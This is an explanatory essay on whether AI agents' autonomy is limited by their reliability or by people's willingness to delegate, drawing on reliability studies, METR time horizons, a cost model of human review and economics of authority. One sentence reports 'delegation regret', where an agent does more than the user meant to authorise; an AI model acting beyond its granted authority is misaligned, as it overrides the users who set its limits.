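# What Limits the Autonomy of AI Agents: Capability or Human Willingness to Delegate

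## What are the two views of what limits agent autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A program that looks up an airline booking and sends the refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the refund policy is not, even if both run on the same model. This definition is close to the one in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, of how customers use its agents. The field has no settled definition, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compiles many competing criteria.

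AI agents can work alone for longer each year, but researchers, company heads and commentators disagree about what limits how much people let them do alone. Some say agents fail too often, or too unpredictably, to work unsupervised. Others say the limit comes from people and institutions, such as firms that would be held responsible for mistakes and users who want the final say. The two views lead to different plans for the next few years, because the first implies that better models will end the need for supervision, while the second implies that people will keep supervising agents even after they no longer need it.

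### Whether an agent can, and whether it may

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models through a simulated airline service desk. Every model could talk to customers, read and edit a database, change or cancel bookings, and issue refunds. The models broke the desk's rules most often by making wrong charges or refunds.

Suppose an airline puts one of these agents on its website. The agent is able to issue refunds, but the airline has to decide how much authority to give it. Using the same model, the airline could let the agent issue any refund without approval, issue refunds only up to fifty dollars, prepare refunds for an employee to confirm, or only explain the refund policy.

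Several terms follow from this. *Capability* is what an agent can do at least some of the time, as tests measure it. *Reliability* is how consistently it does it, including under unusual or hostile conditions. The two come apart even at the same test score. Imagine two agents that each handle 90% of refund requests correctly. One always gets the same ninety cases in a hundred right and always fails the same ten. The other has a 90% chance on every case. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p* for that task, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. An airline can learn which ten cases to send to its staff in the first instance, and has no such remedy in the second. (An agent that failed every time would also score 1, so consistency alone is no recommendation.)

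Consistency is one of four parts of reliability in their scheme. Robustness means that performance holds up when a tool times out or a customer words the same request differently. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Safety, which they define narrowly, means that the agent's failures do limited damage. They left deliberate attacks out of their measurements, but an airline would have to consider them because some customers will try to talk the agent into paying them.

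*Feasible autonomy* is the most an agent could do without human involvement at an acceptable rate of failure. It depends on the agent's reliability and on the stakes. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable when it works unattended. Feasible autonomy also depends on human judgement, because people decide what failure rate is acceptable. An airline might accept an error rate of one in fifty on refunds that a bank could not accept on wire transfers.

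*Granted autonomy* is what people let an agent do without human involvement. It shrinks with every step that needs *human review*, in which a person checks the agent's action or output before it takes effect. It depends on *willingness to delegate*, the readiness of users, firms, professions and lawmakers to let an agent act without checking each step. These parties may disagree. For example, a passenger may be happy to get an instant refund from an agent while the airline's auditors forbid it.

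In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility that brings accountability for the outcome. They expect its terms to depend on the task, especially on how easily someone can verify the result and undo it. Users seem to sort tasks in a similar way. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students working with a general-purpose agent, found that their trust varied by task and that they withdrew it for an action that was irreversible and visible to outsiders. The study also describes "delegation regret", in which the agent makes no error but does more than the user meant to authorise.

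When an agent's feasible autonomy exceeds the autonomy it is granted, Anthropic calls the gap *deployment overhang*. Granting an agent more autonomy than its reliability justifies is *over-delegation*.

### Autonomy as a setting

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the clearest account of autonomy as something people choose. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement, and calls autonomy a "deliberate design decision". Its scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user. To show that capability does not fix the level, the paper describes one research agent at all five, with the same model, tools and request for a report on the use of generative AI.

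| Role of the user | The research agent of Feng and colleagues | An airline's refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | An employee handles the claim and has the agent find the booking |
| Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | The agent checks the fare rules while the employee talks to the passenger |
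| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences and advice; the user can comment and request changes | The agent handles the claim and asks how generous to be in a doubtful case |
| Approver | The agent stops only for blockers, such as a login, and for sign-off on consequential steps | The agent settles the claim and an employee confirms the payment |
| Observer | The agent delivers the finished report; the user can read its log or switch it off | The agent pays; employees can read the log or switch it off |

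The fit is not perfect because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which on an airline's website is the passenger. The table instead treats the airline's employee as the user, because the employee's involvement is what the airline cares about.

Autonomy in this sense also differs from what Feng and colleagues call agency, the range of things an agent has the means to do. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency. If an agent has a browser, a database and a payment system but asks permission before each step, it has high agency and little autonomy. Scales of this kind are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five roles to sort firms' in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

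Capability still affects the choice. An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) ties levels of autonomy to levels of general AI ability. *Defining AI Agents* summarises it as the claim that higher autonomy becomes achievable as capability rises, while Anthropic cites it as treating autonomy as a choice separable from capability. Both readings can be right, because a better model makes a level of autonomy possible and somebody then decides whether to use it.

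The user and the model also help decide how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed" by the model, the user and the product. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval of every action by default. A user can turn that off, and the model may still stop on its own to ask a question. The five roles are better read as describing the combined result of these choices than as a setting the developer controls.

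Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level of autonomy. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is classed as needing only an observer. If not, they run it again with a person who approves or rejects its steps, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it succeeds. The procedure finds the least human involvement an agent needs, which is close to feasible autonomy. But when an agent fails the unaided round, testers can't tell from the score whether it is not good enough or its developer built it to wait for an approval that never comes.

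### The capability view

Holders of the *capability view* think that capability, and above all reliability, determines how quickly people give agents more autonomy. They point out that employers already hire strangers, give them passwords and spending limits, and accept some mistakes because the work is worth the trouble. On this view, an agent as dependable as a competent employee would be easier to take on than a person, since a firm could try it cheaply and then run as many copies as it liked. Firms would deal with the legal and organisational obstacles, as they do for new staff. If firms mostly keep agents under supervision, the most likely reason is that agents are not yet that dependable, and firms will become less cautious as agents fail less often.

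Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who writes on AI, put the capability view briefly in his February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame the slow spread of the technology for what the models cannot yet do. He thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job more than they lack reliability in the narrow sense. Rabanser and colleagues focus on reliability. They attribute the wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their faults, to the human who reviews the code before it takes effect, and they want firms to set minimum reliability scores that an agent must meet before it leaves its trial phase. They are recommending that reliability govern autonomy, while the capability view also forecasts that it will.

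### The willingness view

On the *willingness view*, human and institutional restraint will keep the autonomy that agents are granted well below what is feasible. Even if the airline had an agent that never made a mistake, somebody would still have to answer for its decisions, the security department would still have to give it access to the payment system, and managers would still have to rearrange jobs designed around human clerks. Some customers and employees would want a person to decide even when the person would decide no better. Better models don't remove these obstacles, and firms, legislatures and habits change at their own pace, so on this view the gap will last and may widen as agents improve.

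The best-known proponents of the view that human willingness to delegate limits autonomy are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the speed of human, organisational and institutional change limits how fast any technology spreads, and they expect the large economic effects of AI to take decades. Anthropic holds part of this view. It claims that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, but does not forecast that the gap will last. Feng and colleagues also start from the premise that autonomy need not follow capability, but they focus on how developers should choose how much autonomy to give agents.

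Like the capability view, this view is a forecast, not a recommendation. Someone can believe that people should tightly limit agents' autonomy and still expect that commercial pressure will lead people not to.

The two views overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor also worked on the reliability study with Rabanser, and their essay names a "capability-reliability gap" as a major barrier to useful agents. They think both limits are real, but they hold the willingness view because they believe people would still take a long time to delegate to agents after the gap closed.

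### The middle position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a middle position in the same interview. He told Patel that capability grows exponentially and that adoption follows on a second exponential, which is fast but "not infinitely fast". He named obstacles of both kinds. Agents that operate a computer through its screen must become reliable enough to deploy widely, and large firms must put even a good product through legal and security checks. His company sells agents, which gives him a reason to expect short delays.

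On this view, the limit that matters may be reliability for one task and permission for another, and it may change from year to year for the same task. Anthropic suggests that trust may build more slowly in law and medicine than in programming, because programmers can run code to see whether it works, while checking a legal or medical opinion can take considerable effort.

### What would count as evidence

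People on both sides expect agents to be supervised today, so observing supervision doesn't show which view is right. The informative cases are those in which either capability or people's willingness to delegate changes while the other stays the same.

The two views predict different outcomes when an agent improves while rules and habits stay the same. If reliability limits autonomy, people should soon supervise the agent less, but if institutions limit it, approvals should stay in place long after the agent's error rate has fallen below that of the staff who approve its work. Anthropic reasons in this way about Claude Code. If autonomy depended only on model capability, the time the agent works before stopping should jump with each new model. In the longest sessions it rose smoothly instead, and Anthropic concludes that other factors contribute, such as users' growing trust and improvements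 to the product. The smooth rise is good evidence that model capability alone doesn't determine autonomy, but it is weaker evidence against the capability view than it seems. A better product can make an agent more reliable between model releases, and users who trust it more after months of work may have learned how reliable it already was.

The opposite case, in which the rules loosen and the agent stays the same, would be better evidence of which limit applies. For example, an airline might stop requiring approval for refunds because an insurer has agreed to cover wrong ones. If the agent then issues refunds correctly, permission was the limit, but if the airline brings approval back after a month of errors, the limit was reliability. Comparing firms can also help separate the two. If two firms use the same agent for the same task at the same stakes and only one lets it act alone, the difference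 comes from the firms.

People's stated reasons for delegating or not are also evidence. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes an established framework with four factors behind willingness to delegate (motivation, difficulty, risk and trust), of which trust correlates most strongly with people's preferences. Trust fits both views, however, because it may track how well the agent performs or may have little to do with it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, gave everyday and work scenarios to 289 American adults. Besides the effect of trust, they found that people who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation, and making agents more reliable would not remove that worry. Many respondents were happy for the AI to do much of a task as long as a human kept some involvement or the final say. These answers are about imagined situations,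 and people may act differently once an agent has saved them time.

Usage figures can overstate what agents can safely do, because people sometimes delegate too much. An airline that lets its agent pay refunds unchecked has shown that it is willing to delegate. To find out whether the agent was ready, someone has to compare the number of wrong refunds it pays with the number employees used to pay.

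## When does it pay to let an agent act without human review?

Whether it is cheapest for the airline to leave refund claims to its employees, have its agent settle them under review or let the agent settle them alone depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the agent's reliability, here simply the chance that it settles a claim correctly
- *V*, the value of a correctly settled claim
- *L*, the further loss when a wrong settlement goes through
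- *H*, the cost of having an employee do the work
- *C*, the cost of having an employee check the agent's work
- *d*, the share of the agent's errors that the check catches

### What each option costs

Suppose for now that employees make no mistakes, and that when a reviewer catches an error the claim stays unsettled, so the airline forgoes *V* but avoids *L*. Each option then has an expected cost per claim, measured relative to a claim settled correctly at no cost.

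| Option | Expected cost per claim |
|---|---|
| An employee does it | *H* |
| The agent does it and an employee reviews | (1 − *p*)(*V* + (1 − *d*)*L*) + *C* |
| The agent does it alone | (1 − *p*)(*V* + *L*) |

The agent gets a claim wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Every error costs *V*, plus *L* if no reviewer catches it. Delegating with review is therefore cheaper than doing the work oneself when (1 − *p*)(*V* + (1 − *d*)*L*) + *C* is less than *H*, and delegating without review is cheaper when (1 − *p*)(*V* + *L*) is less than *H*. Review saves (1 − *p*)*dL* and costs *C*, so the airline should drop it once (1 − *p*)*dL* is less than *C*, regardless of *V* and *H*.

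Take a claim with *V* = $200, *L* = $1,000, *C* = $20, *d* = 0.8 and *H* = $100. Delegating with review costs 400(1 − *p*) + 20 dollars, which is less than $100 once the agent is right more than 80% of the time. Review saves 800(1 − *p*) dollars, which falls below its $20 cost at 97.5%. So employees should do the work when reliability is below 80%, the agent should do it under review from 80% to 97.5%, and the agent should work alone above that. The two bounds move when the other quantities change:

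| Change to the example | Delegate with review above | Drop review above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 97.5% |
| *L* rises to $10,000 | 96.4% | 99.75% |
| A cap on refunds cuts *L* to $200 | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Review costs $10 | 77.5% | 98.75% |
| Employees get 5% of claims wrong, at full cost | 65% | 97.5% |
| Review catches only 10% of errors | never | 91.7% |

Review is worth its cost everywhere between the bounds, so a firm that keeps reviewing an agent as it improves from 82% to 97% is not being timid. This holds even if the agent makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Fallible employees are a reason to delegate sooner, but at 97% a $20 check still saves $24 on average. If a firm still requires approval after an agent overtakes its reviewers, that is therefore weaker evidence of institutional restraint than it looks.

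In the last row of the table, where review catches a tenth of errors, the task passes straight from employees to unsupervised agents, because such weak review is not worth $20 at any reliability where delegation pays. Review is worth using only if *d* exceeds (*C*/*H*)(1 + *V*/*L*), which is 24% in the example. Reviewers can fall short of that. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) infers a detection rate of about 9% for one clinician who read 38 cases with an AI's help, though the figure is meant as an illustration and depends on a single case (the AI alone got 14 right and the clinician using it got 15).

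If an employee who catches an error also redoes the claim, review becomes slightly more attractive and the bounds move to 75% and 97.7%. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a newsletter essay, does a similar calculation, measured in hours of work. If an AI succeeds 72% of the time on a seven-hour task, and a person spends an hour judging each answer and redoes the task when the answer is bad, the person still saves about three hours on average. Much of that saving depends on the assumption that the person recognises every bad answer.

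### Which quantities the two views stress

People who hold the capability view focus on *p*. As *p* approaches 1, every term containing *L* vanishes, and a firm that still reviews the agent spends $20 a claim to catch almost no errors. Better models raise *p* while *V* and *H* stay roughly constant, so on this view tasks cross their bounds one after another, starting with those where mistakes cost least. In the example, when *L* is $10,000, an agent that is right 97.5% of the time still has to cut its errors tenfold before a firm should stop reviewing its work.

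The willingness view puts more weight on *L*, which liability and bad publicity can inflate, and on a cost the three rules leave out, *K*, the price a person or firm puts on giving up the final say. The airline then drops review only when (1 − *p*)*dL* + *K* is less than *C*. If *K* is $10, the bound rises from 97.5% to 98.75%, which an improving agent would reach before long. If *K* is more than $20, the airline never drops review, even for an agent that is never wrong. A law that requires a human signature has the same effect.

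Both sides could accept this arithmetic but would disagree about whether *K* is larger than the cost of a check and whether *K* shrinks as people get used to agents.

### Authority on paper and in practice

Economists asked when a boss should let a subordinate decide long before the question arose for software. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each spend effort finding out which of several projects is best, and each has a favourite. The boss picks her own favourite if she has learned the facts. Otherwise she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could leave her with something worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss keeps formal authority.

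The same can happen when people approve an AI agent's work. An airline's log may show that an employee confirmed every refund, but if the employee has ten seconds for each, the agent is making the decisions. By Aghion and Tirole's equations, with both parties' efforts held fixed, the right to overrule is worth *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B* to the boss, where *E* is the chance that the boss is informed, *e* is the chance that the subordinate is, *B* is the boss's gain from her favourite project, and *α* is the fraction of that gain she would get from the subordinate's favourite. The right is worth nothing to a boss who never knows enough to use it, which is the case of low *d* again.

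They give two main reasons for handing over formal authority as well: subordinates whom nobody can overrule have more reason to find things out, and people accept a job more readily if they can decide the matters they care about. Neither reason applies easily to an AI agent, which draws no wage and probably doesn't try harder when it has the final say. The economic case for agent autonomy rests more on saving human time. Their account of overload does apply to agents. A boss with many subordinates finds it costlier to monitor each one, so *C* is unlikely to stay at $20 for an employee who oversees fifty agents. Tomašev and colleagues note that for high-stakes tasks the cost of monitoring can make a human the cheaper choice. In the example, this happens when *H* is the smallest of the three costs.

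Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, an arrangement between requiring prior approval and requiring none. The subordinate acts first, and the boss stops the project later only if the mistake is worse than the cost of reversing it. An airline could let its agent pay refunds at once and recover the wrong ones after an audit. For errors the audit finds in time, *L* shrinks to the cost of getting the money back. The arrangement doesn't help with a deleted database or a confidential email sent to the wrong person.

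*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012) tested the model in a laboratory and found something like *K*. Participants playing the boss could keep the right to choose a project or hand it to a partner. When delegating would have raised their expected earnings, they did so only about 40% of the time. Their beliefs about how hard the partner would work were reasonable, so pessimism doesn't explain their reluctance. Those whom a partner had just overruled were less likely to delegate in the next round than those who had stayed ignorant, though both groups earned the same. People also delegated more in a version of the game where nobody could overrule them, although delegating was less profitable there. The paper suggests that people want to avoid the regret of having known better and been unable to act on it.

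These people were delegating to other people, and the sums were small. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports a similar preference in negotiations with AI help. Participants tended to prefer an AI advisor to an AI delegate that would have acted for them, even though the advisor left them more to think about. Those who preferred the advisor valued feeling "in control". The study calls this a control premium but treats the explanation as provisional.

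### What people respond to when they delegate

The three rules describe what a person who knows all the quantities and cares only about cost should do. Research on what people want to delegate partly fits these rules. Lubars and Tan (2019) introduced the framework of motivation, difficulty, risk and trust in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, and collected about a thousand ratings of 100 tasks from American online workers. Trust in the machine's ability is a belief about *p*, the impact of a failure is part of *L*, and the effort a task takes is part of *H*. Motivation can make *H* negative. Respondents wanted much less AI involvement in reading bedtime stories to their child than in scheduling an important business meeting, though they rated the meeting as riskier.

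The link with trust was strongest for belief in the machine's ability (a correlation of 0.52 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to somebody else). None of the risk measures had a significant correlation once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The average respondent did not want full automation for any of the 100 tasks. That result is little evidence of attitudes now, because it came before agents built on language models were in use, but a later experiment also found a weak effect of risk. In *Delegating or Doing?*, students were no less inclined to use an assistant for deleting records than for less destructive operations, and about half of the variation in use was between students. *Delegating or Doing?* describes its result on risk as inconclusive. A wrong deletion in an application built for an experiment also does the student no harm,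 so *L* may have been close to zero for every operation.

Wheeler and colleagues found that people who expected an agent to save them money wanted more automation, but that concern about privacy had no effect after adjustment for other factors.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so people act on their estimate of it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought the AI more accurate were substantially more likely to delegate decisions to it. People who overestimate *p* drop review too early. As a remedy, *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes that experts judge the AI's output on pilot tasks and that the firm use their judgements to set a threshold. Output that passes goes out without review, and a person handles the rest.

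Pilots need more test cases, and so cost more, as the stakes rise. To be 95% confident that an agent is right more than 97.5% of the time, a firm needs about 120 test cases without an error. For 99.75%, it needs about 1,200. The cases must also resemble those the agent will meet later, including attempts by customers to cheat it.

Another difficulty is that the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who bears *L*, and the law only partly settles who does. Huang and colleagues model a worker and an institution with different stakes. In their example, the worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, so handing the task over unchecked lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 units and the institution's by 2.6. A worker who is poor at checking will hand the task over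 if doing it takes more than 1.4 units of effort. Only three-tenths of that effort, which never exceeds 5 units, counts toward the institution's payoff, so the handover saves the institution at most 1.5 units, less than the 2.6 it loses.

A better AI can make this worse. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker's expected loss halves to 0.7, and some workers who used to do the task properly now let the AI's work through unchecked, which leaves the institution worse off. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding workers for checking reduces the problem when the employer can observe the checking.

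The three rules also treat each task as separate, but an agent often builds on its own earlier steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread through unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, a firm should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise review none. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. In the paper's example, an agent should take 78% of its actions without review when the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is four-fifths.

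Finally, *L* is an average, so it doesn't show how large the worst losses can be. A mean loss of $1,000 might consist of 999 harmless errors and one that costs a million dollars. At 97.5% reliability without review, that is one million-dollar loss in every 40,000 claims. A large airline can treat it as a running expense, but a travel agency that handles 4,000 claims a year would face roughly a one-in-ten chance each year of a loss it might not survive. The agency would be right to keep paying for review well past the bound. Even a large airline is less protected if every copy of an agent makes the same mistake, because it could pay thousands of wrong refunds before anyone noticed. A daily limit on what the agent can pay out may protect better against such losses than another percentage point of reliability.

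## How strong is the case that reliability sets the pace?

The best-known argument for the capability view starts from wages. Patel estimates that employers pay people more than $50 trillion, even though hiring is slow and a new employee may turn out to be bad at the job. An AI agent should be easier to take on, because it can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm can make as many copies as it wants, which can share what each one knows. So if agents could do the work, firms would hire them. Firms still mostly hire people, so agents can't do the work yet.

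It is doubtful that an agent is easier to take on than a person. After generations of hiring people, firms have standard contracts, probation periods and managers who know roughly what to expect of a new accountant, but they have little of this for agents.

### Patel and Amodei on diffusion

Patel put the argument to Amodei in their February 2026 interview, when he called diffusion "cope". Amodei answered that diffusion was real and that the limits of the models explained only part of it. His example was Claude Code, which any developer can install. Developers at large companies have no reason to adopt it later than those at startups, yet startups adopt such products many months before a large food seller does. The large company's lawyers, security staff and compliance staff all have to approve the product. Then the executives who agreed to the spending have to explain it to people two levels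 down and plan the rollout to, say, 3,000 developers.

Because of delays like these, Amodei expects adoption to follow capability on a second curve. He argued that this curve is also steep, citing Anthropic's revenue, which he said had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 and $10 billion in 2025.

The comparison between firms is the strongest part of his reply, because the product is the same and only the buyers differ. But an old company often has old software, on which the same agent may fail more often. The example also shows only when firms start using an agent, and gives little evidence of how much they then let it do without review.

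The two men disagreed less than the word "cope" suggests. Patel accepted that rollout might cause a slight slowdown. Amodei said that existing models fell well short of a "country of geniuses in a data center". He guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow within a year or two of models reaching that level, and doubted that it could take five. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months, and he wanted them to improve further.

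Patel's own experience supports the capability view better than the wage argument does. For years he has tried to build tools that use language models for jobs such as picking the best clips from a transcript. He rates the models' work at perhaps seven out of ten and still hires people, because he can coach an employee over months and can't do the same with a model. A podcast host needs nobody's permission to use a model, so institutional caution doesn't explain his choice. But his experience doesn't show that reliability is the obstacle, since a model that consistently did seven-out-of-ten work would not satisfy him.

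### Half the time and most of the time

The clearest numbers on reliability come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls below a given level. The headline figure uses a 50% success rate, and the horizon at 80% is much shorter.

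| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 to 4 h | at least 4 |

The 50% figure for Mythos Preview comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updated in May 2026 to include the model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of such forecasts, the commentator Naam reads the 80% figure off METR's chart as 4 hours. The o3 and GPT-5 figures are older and come from an earlier set of tasks. A forum user, tdo (2025), collected them in *tdko's Shortform* when METR tested GPT-5.

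The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon stayed near five while the 50% horizon grew at least sevenfold, which fits the view that capability is the limit. If horizons double every four months, as METR's chart long suggested, agents go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time in about eight to ten months.

However, firms that want to stop checking agents' work need them to succeed more than four times in five. In the airline example, review paid for itself until the success rate passed 97.5%. METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. On that assumption, the 99% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by *r* to the power 3.3 (ln 99 / ln 4), where *r* is the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. For Mythos Preview, this gives about ten minutes if the 80% horizon is 4 hours, and under four minutes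 if it is 3. In either case, the 99% horizon would need more than six doublings to reach the current 50% horizon, which would take over two years at the same pace.

That extrapolation is rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without the straight-line assumption. He found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AIs than tasks which take 30, so a small change in the data could move a horizon in this range a long way. It is safer to conclude that dependable unattended work lags the headline horizon by years than to give a horizon for it in minutes.

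METR warns against reading much into the longest horizons, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos Preview. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the set had only 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) soon described it as nearly saturated. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

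An independent check supports METR's growth trend more strongly than its time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error should shift the 50% and 80% horizons together, so the gap between them is probably more trustworthy than either estimate.

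METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing press coverage, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

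The models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the designs useful. The same article describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below" a year earlier. That is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, but it suggests quick improvement.

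### How small errors add up

Suppose the airline asks an agent to reconcile a month of refunds, which takes 100 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If any mistake spoils the result, the agent will get the whole job right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), which may be too unreliable to be useful. To get the job right nine times in ten, it would need to be right on 99.9% of steps.

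The agent can also reach a success rate of nine in ten by catching and correcting 90% of its own mistakes, which cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. How easily it can do this depends on the work. A programming agent can run its code and see it fail, but a wrong refund looks like any other until an auditor or a passenger objects.

But compounding can't fully explain why agents fail. If agents made task-ruining mistakes at a constant rate per minute of work, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8). METR's ratios are higher, so agents fail more often on shorter tasks, and less often on longer ones, than compounding predicts. This is probably because some tasks, however short, need a skill the agent lacks. A firm could tolerate these failures if it knew in advance which tasks those were.

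### Whether agents have become more dependable

Rabanser and colleagues also compared models released over 24 months, up to mid-2026. Overall reliability rose only a little, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on the simulated airline desk and barely on GAIA, a test that involves browsing the web and working with files. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents also coped better with failed tools than with rewordings of the same customer request.

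Some results were more encouraging for an airline. The newest models broke the desk's rules much less often than older ones, and their stated confidence came closer to their success rate. On the airline desk, they generally got better at giving wrong answers lower confidence, which a firm needs in order to send doubtful cases to its staff. On GAIA, that ability didn't improve noticeably, and in some of the latest models it got worse.

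Rabanser and colleagues used a narrow sample. They had to drop 24 of the 50 airline tasks because the tasks contained errors, and they tried only one software set-up per test. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. More recently, OpenAI, which has an interest in a good result, said that its November model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). Its average accuracy must then lie between 62.5%, if it always fails the same questions, and 91%, if it sometimes fails many different ones.

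These results support the claim that reliability limits autonomy today, but they weaken the case for expecting that limit to go away soon. People who hold the capability view often expect autonomy to grow as fast as benchmark scores. If reliability sets the pace and rises more slowly than the scores, their view implies that autonomy will grow more slowly than they expect.

### Agents on real work

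Tests may overstate or understate what agents can do, so figures from actual work matter more. OpenAI's researchers are a useful case because they are keen users and work for the company that makes the agents, though it tightened security restrictions on agents in July. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still needed significant steering. An automated classifier produced the figure, and in some cases people may have intervened because they changed their minds, not because the agent needed help, so the share of tasks that needed help could be lower.

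According to the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds success rates of 72% for technical questions and 29% for building training and test environments. A manager who trusted an employee with one of these jobs would not usually expect them to do so much worse at another, which is one reason agents may be harder to take on than Patel supposes.

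Naam infers from such company data that the 80% horizon on real research work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap may come from METR's human testers, who were skilled programmers but not specialists in each task; a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. OpenAI also raises the possibility that researchers hand over different work as agents improve. If that work is harder, the success rates will understate the agents' progress. Naam's estimates are therefore less certain than his broader point that agents do much worse on messy work than on tasks a program can grade.

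A trial outside the AI companies supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks at Epoch AI, a research institute. None of the models, including the two that lead the institute's capabilities index, met its standard for an employee.

Agents can be very useful without working alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because researchers used AI as an assistant but stayed in control. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders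 can't check either finding.

### What coding does and doesn't show

Agents have spread fastest in programming, which is among the things they do best. This fits the capability view. Their spread did not require an overhaul of employment law. Spending has followed too. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more.

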